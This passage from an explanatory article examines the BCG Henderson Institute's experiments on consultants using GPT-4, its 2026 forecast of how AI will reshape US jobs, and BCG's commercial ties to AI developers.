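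Copying alone cannot explain all the extra wrong answers. About 44% of self-automators, or some 29 people, handed in GPT-4's output unchanged. The people with GPT-4 gave 85 wrong answers, about 47 more than they would have given at the control group's error rate. Even if all 29 copiers were wrong because of GPT-4, at least 18 of the extra errors came from people who did more with the tool. Candelon and colleagues report that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer.

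The claims about skill are the weakest part of this research. The task took only about half an hour. Interviews can show what people believe they learned, but not whether they could use it a month later. To find that out, researchers would need to give a test without AI, like the one in Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment, but weeks later.

### How much one case can show

Because the researchers built the case to defeat GPT-4, it cannot show how often AI misleads people at work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the single task "an inherent limitation", but argue that even one problem beyond the AI's abilities can reduce overall performance disproportionately if people rely on it too heavily. This is plausible, since a well-written plan for the wrong brand is still bad advice. But no participant did both kinds of task, so the experiment did not measure this effect on overall performance.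 The argument is also about how much harm an error can do, so it doesn't answer the criticism about how common such errors are.

The kind of task may also explain some of the difference between the two arms, since people mostly had to create something in one and make a decision in the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues consider their results consistent with a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that AI brings larger gains when people create content than when they make judgements. They add that both effects can occur within one project. If the kind of task explains most of the difference, though, managers could often guess in advance where AI is risky, and the frontier would be less jagged than its name implies.

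Downes goes further and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The company is fictional, so there is no real outcome to check, and "correct" means the answer the designers intended. However, 84.5% of consultants working without GPT-4 reached that answer, which is hard to explain unless the material pointed to it, at least to people with BCG's training.

### Newer models and later uses of "jagged"

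The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and the business case was probably near the limit of its abilities even then, since better prompting could get it to the right brand. A current model would very likely solve the case from the plain instructions. The 2023 percentages therefore don't show how often today's tools would mislead consultants on similar work, but they are still useful evidence of how professionals behave when an AI system is convincingly wrong. If people also check less as systems improve, as the recruiter study suggests, the remaining errors may be rarer but harder to catch.

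AI ability is still uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote a 2025 blog post in which Andrej Karpathy, a leading AI developer, gave one reason. Developers can train models by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, as in mathematics or programming, so abilities rise sharply around such subjects. Questions of business strategy rarely have answers that can be verified this way.

Professionals can also underestimate AI. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) describes an experiment in which 70,000 job applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts.

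The word "jagged" has since spread and changed its meaning. Mollick popularised the "jagged frontier" in the One Useful Thing newsletter and then in *Co-Intelligence*. In July 2024 Karpathy advised people to use language models for what they are good at while watching for "jagged edges". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke in a 2025 podcast interview of "artificial jagged intelligence", which progresses dramatically but still makes mistakes in arithmetic or in counting the Rs in "strawberry". Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite both men as evidence that the industry has recognised their idea. But Karpathy and Pichai were describing what AI can do by itself, whereas Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the frontier in their published article by how well people perform with AI.

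An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it. GPT-4's first answer to the business case was wrong, yet 65% of the consultants who used it were right, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without it. In the recruiter study, the better AI system was right about 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time, barely more than recruiters without AI. In both experiments, the accuracy of people using AI fell between that of people alone and that of the AI alone.

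## The institute's second experiment, surveys and job forecasts

The consultants in the 2023 experiment did familiar kinds of work. In spring 2024 the institute ran a second experiment, with Emma Wiles of Boston University and OpenAI's economic research team, to test whether generative AI also lets people do work they have no training for. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) told managers in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* that the answer was "an unequivocal yes". Wiles, Krayer and colleagues are more guarded in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the academic paper on the experiment. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that adds strength only while someone is wearing it.

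### Consultants doing data science

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned 986 BCG consultants to two groups. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and received 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other had no AI and received training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Everyone then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three.

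The coding task was to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two sets of sales data and found the top five customers. For the statistics task, participants looked for mistakes in analyses like those ChatGPT produces and interpreted the output of statistical models. The prediction task was to work out from past international football results how predictable each match had been. BCG data scientists and OpenAI researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong by itself. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI, and their average score became the benchmark.

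Only 487 of the 986 consultants finished both tasks. The losses were similar in the two groups, and the main results held when the researchers allowed for uneven dropout. As a share of the data scientists' benchmark, the scores were:

| Task | With GPT-4 | Without AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86% | 37% | 49 |
| Statistics | 88% | 68% | 20 |
| Prediction | 74% | 57% | 17 |

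Several models would have been valid, so the prediction scores measure how close an answer came to the nearest answer from a data scientist. Wiles and colleagues report that gap as 17 points in their results and 18 in their abstract. In BCG's *Pushing GenAI’s Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024), the company's chief executive put it at 13 without explaining the difference.

The 86% for coding is less impressive than it sounds. The task had one right answer, which took ten correct steps to reach. Five of the 167 people who handed in the task with GPT-4's help reached that answer, and nobody in the group without AI did. Because so few people succeeded completely, the researchers scored them on the share of steps they got right. By the study's strict marking, 97% of the AI users would have given a wrong answer to a manager who wanted the names of the top five customers.

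The data scientists also worked without AI, which they would be unlikely to do in practice. On coding, the AI users fell 14 points short of the data scientists. Wiles and colleagues write that the two groups did equally well because this gap was within the margin of error. The gap in statistics was smaller, at 12 points, but statistically significant, so the coding comparison is probably just less precise.

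Still, a gain of 49 points is very large, and beginners shared in it. Sack and colleagues report that consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the benchmark with GPT-4 and 29% without it. Those who were already comfortable with coding came within about five points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. Sack and colleagues suspect that coders benefit from an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into parts one can check. This is a guess, since people who code also differ in other ways, such as how much mathematics they have studied.

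On the prediction task, GPT-4 tended to get the goal wrong when people pasted in the whole question. Sack and colleagues write that its users were more likely to be misled than people working without it, much as in the 2023 business case. But GPT-4 users were also 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly, and on average they did better.

### What was left without the tool

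Afterwards everyone answered five questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as filtering rows in Python and the chance of getting three heads in a row. The AI users did no better than the control group. People who had done the coding task also did no better on the coding question than people who had not, so participants seem to have learned little from a 90-minute task, with or without AI.

Repeating the tasks would have given stronger evidence. Five short questions would miss a modest gain in knowledge, and many consultants presumably knew the coin-toss answer already. Nobody had told participants to expect a test, either. But it would be surprising if people who had never coded could write the program unaided an hour later, and Wiles and colleagues are probably right that the new ability depended on the tool.

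The experiment could not show whether months of AI use would build skill or erode it. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), BCG consultants outside the institute, warn in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* that frequent users may gradually lose critical thinking and judgement.

Using GPT-4 also left people with a worse idea of where its abilities ended. Before and after the experiment, participants estimated how likely it was to solve various problems. GPT-4 could not solve four of the seven problems in the second round, including finding the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. The AI users were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the control group that it could solve these four. The researchers had expected practice to improve people's judgement. Perhaps a tool seems more capable in general just after it has helped someone with a hard task, in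 which case experience is a poor way to find the jagged frontier.

### How the job forecast works

In April 2026 the institute moved from studying single tasks to studying the whole US labour market. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Emerson, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs within two to three years, and that 10% to 15% could disappear in about five years, or perhaps later. Emerson, Kropp and their colleagues are mostly BCG consultants, but the institute published the forecast as its own.

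The model covers about 165 million jobs in some 1,500 roles, as classified by the data company Revelio Labs. Emerson and colleagues split each role into tasks and asked whether today's AI could do each one. A task counted as automatable if it needed no physical presence and little emotional intelligence or negotiation, was well structured, followed established rules and used data an AI agent could access. A role's automation potential is the share of working time spent on such tasks, which averages 40%.

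For roles above that average, which hold 43% of jobs, the researchers judged whether AI would assist or replace the worker, which depends on how much the role relies on judgement, trust and open-ended problems. They also estimated whether cheaper output would lead customers to buy more, using past responses to price changes and the number of unfilled vacancies. They considered how easily an industry could expand, given the need for capital or licences. They skipped these steps for roles below the average and divided those roles at 25%.

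| Segment | Share of US jobs | Effect of AI | Demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 5% | Assists | Can grow | Software engineers |
| Rebalanced | 14% | Assists | Limited | Content marketers |
| Divergent | 12% | Replaces | Can grow | Insurance sales agents |
| Substituted | 12% | Replaces | Limited | Call-centre representatives |
| Enabled | 23% | 25% to 40% of time automatable | Not assessed | Lab technicians |
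| Limited-exposure | 34% | Under 25% of time automatable | Not assessed | Teachers, physicians |

Call-centre representatives show how the steps fit together. Much of their work is looking up accounts, explaining policies and following troubleshooting scripts, so they pass the 40% mark. AI can handle many of these calls from start to finish, so it replaces labour. Customers don't ring more often when calls become cheaper to answer, so demand is limited and the role falls into the substituted segment. If 60% of the representatives' time were automatable (an invented figure), the model would count 60 of every 100 jobs as vulnerable and the other 40 as reshaped.

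For a divergent role, the researchers multiply the loss by another factor between 0.5 and 1, because growing demand saves some of the jobs. With the same 60%, 30 to 60 of every 100 insurance agent jobs would be vulnerable.

The published shares allow a rough check of the totals. Substituted and divergent roles together make up 24% of jobs. For 10% to 15% of all jobs to be vulnerable, those roles must have an average automation potential of about 50% to 70%, and companies must turn nearly all of the time saved into job cuts. The estimate may be too high, since firms often keep people whose work has become partly automatic. It is just as possible that the estimate is too low, because the model holds AI at its early-2026 abilities for five years and leaves out most robots. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge both limits of the model and say they are describing potential exposure, not forecasting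 unemployment.

### What counts as "reshaped", and how the forecast could fail

A job counts as reshaped if AI materially changes how someone does it and the job survives. Amplified, rebalanced and enabled roles make up 42% of jobs. Adding the substituted and divergent jobs that survive brings the total to 51% to 56%, which matches the published range after rounding.

More than two-fifths of the reshaped jobs are therefore enabled ones, such as a clinical assistant who uses AI to take notes. Emerson and colleagues write that AI will not fundamentally change how such work is structured, although they open their article by saying that reshaping will bring many employees "radically new expectations". Without the enabled roles, the headline figure for reshaped jobs would be roughly 30% of all jobs.

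The forecast's two-to-three-year period ends between April 2028 and April 2029, but Emerson and colleagues don't name a measurement that would show whether the forecast was right. It could already look true by a loose standard, since 72% of employees in BCG's 2026 survey said that AI had considerably changed the skills expected of them. A better test would be to choose a sample of jobs now, record how people in them spend their time, and repeat the measurement in 2029. The forecast would be wrong if far fewer than half of the jobs had changed materially.

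Job losses are easier to count, and 10% to 15% comes to between 16 and 25 million jobs. The institute expects these losses by about spring 2031 but says they may come later. Total employment would be a poor test of the forecast because the institute also expects AI to create an unspecified number of jobs. The sorting of roles is easier to prove wrong. The model would have put important occupations in the wrong segments if, by 2031, call centres had adopted AI widely and still employed as many people as before, or if many software engineers had lost their jobs. Emerson and colleagues concede that software engineering could move to the divergent segment if AI masters system design and quality checking as well as coding.

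### Other forecasts and the jobs data so far

In the March 2026 study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public for their forecasts. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. An ageing population would produce a similar decline anyway. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the median economist expected a fall of 1.6 percentage points over five years.

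The institute counts jobs that AI might remove, before displaced workers find new ones, whereas participation is measured after people have moved, retired or kept searching. Both forecasts can therefore be right if most displaced workers find other work, although the economists' forecast looks much milder. If 10% to 15% of workers lost their jobs and gave up looking for others, participation would drop by about six to nine points. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that most of the economists expected employment to shrink among office clerks and customer service clerks, whom the institute also considers at risk.

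McKinsey, a rival consultancy that sells similar services, published a higher estimate of changed jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that more than 70% of US workers could need some "reinvention", because new tasks may take up more than 15% of their time. The result depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses for counting a job as changed.

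The evidence from late 2026 shows little job loss so far. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey of companies. About a year earlier, 32% of respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months; in the latest round, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the early effects on employment looked positive. These findings neither confirm nor refute a forecast that puts most of the losses several years away, but they suggest that companies have been overestimating how fast AI would let them cut staff.

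### BCG's survey of employees

The AI at Work survey comes from BCG itself, not from the institute. BCG surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 countries and regions for the fourth edition, in 2026. Among white-collar employees without managerial duties, 74% used AI regularly, and 42% of those users said it saved them at least a full working day each week. Of all respondents, 47% said they spent more time directing AI than doing the work themselves. Among regular users, 67% reported greater job satisfaction and 41% a heavier mental load.

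Survey answers like these are useful for tracking how many people use AI and how they feel about it, but they are a poor measure of productivity. To say how much time AI has saved, people must guess how long the work would have taken without it, and they may forget the time they or their colleagues later spend fixing mistakes. In the 2023 business case, consultants with GPT-4 could have correctly reported that they finished sooner, but more of their answers were wrong. Saved hours also don't necessarily lead to extra output. In BCG's survey, 66% of respondents said they got little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved, and more than half did not put it into strategic work.

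BCG concludes from a survey that a clear strategy raises the measurable business impact of AI by 25 percentage points, and better tools alone by about five. A survey taken at one moment can't show that strategy caused the difference, because companies with a clear strategy may also be better run or richer. BCG also sells strategy advice, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

### Competitive advantage, regulation and geopolitics

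The institute also works with MIT Sloan Management Review on a series of studies about AI in companies. One dealt with the value that employees, not only their employers, get from the technology.

In an article for the BCG Henderson Institute, Jay Barney of the University of Utah and Martin Reeves argue that generative AI will not give companies a lasting competitive advantage, because every surviving rival will soon have it too. It can still add to an advantage that rivals cannot copy with AI. BCG's *Look for New Ways to Create Value When Deploying GenAI* summarises a later article, which cites the institute's research on 800 US public companies as evidence that competition is already eroding the productivity gains. A company that gains no advantage from AI may still have to buy it to keep up with rivals, so this argument does not necessarily conflict with BCG's business of selling AI projects.

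In a 2021 Harvard Business Review article, Candelon and three co-authors advised companies to prepare for AI regulation before it arrived. Under Lang, the institute has also written about the rivalry between the US and China in generative AI and the position of smaller powers.

### BCG's commercial interest and outside checks

BCG sells the kind of help the institute's articles recommend, such as redesigning work and retraining staff. BCG (2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, more than 40% of it from AI and technology services. AI work alone accounted for 25%, or about $3.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). The chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, has spoken of a near "infinite need" among companies for help with AI. BCG ties more of its fees on the largest AI projects to results such as lower costs.

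BCG also has ties to two leading AI developers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that the firm joined three other consultancies in February 2026 in promoting OpenAI's platform for AI agents. By July, BCG had become an "Elite Partner", the highest tier in OpenAI's partner network (BCG, 2026). It has worked with Anthropic since September 2023, when it announced that clients would get access to Claude 2 (BCG, 2023). A week later, it published its account of the GPT-4 experiment. Anthropic now also supplies Claude credits and training for BCG's work with social-impact organisations, according to BCG's *AI Poised to Transform Social Impact at Scale*. BCG's own employees use AI tools daily, and nearly 4,000 of the 33,500 build AI workflows.

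These interests bear most directly on the 2024 experiment, which tested an OpenAI product on tasks that OpenAI staff had helped write. The academic paper's eight authors all had a financial tie to one of the two companies: six were or had been BCG employees, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. They disclose these ties and report findings that do not help sales, such as the overconfidence of ChatGPT users. The 2023 study, which academics led, was more independent.

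Outsiders can check the experiments more easily than the institute's other work. Wiles and colleagues preregistered their experiment, as the 2023 team had done. Their *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* contains the tasks, marking schemes and survey questions, so another employer could repeat the experiment with its own staff and a newer model. The job forecast draws partly on public US statistics for tasks, prices and vacancies, but rerunning it would also require Revelio's headcounts and the institute's scores for each role. Another pollster could ask a new sample the AI at Work questions, but only employers' records could show whether the hours people report saving are real.
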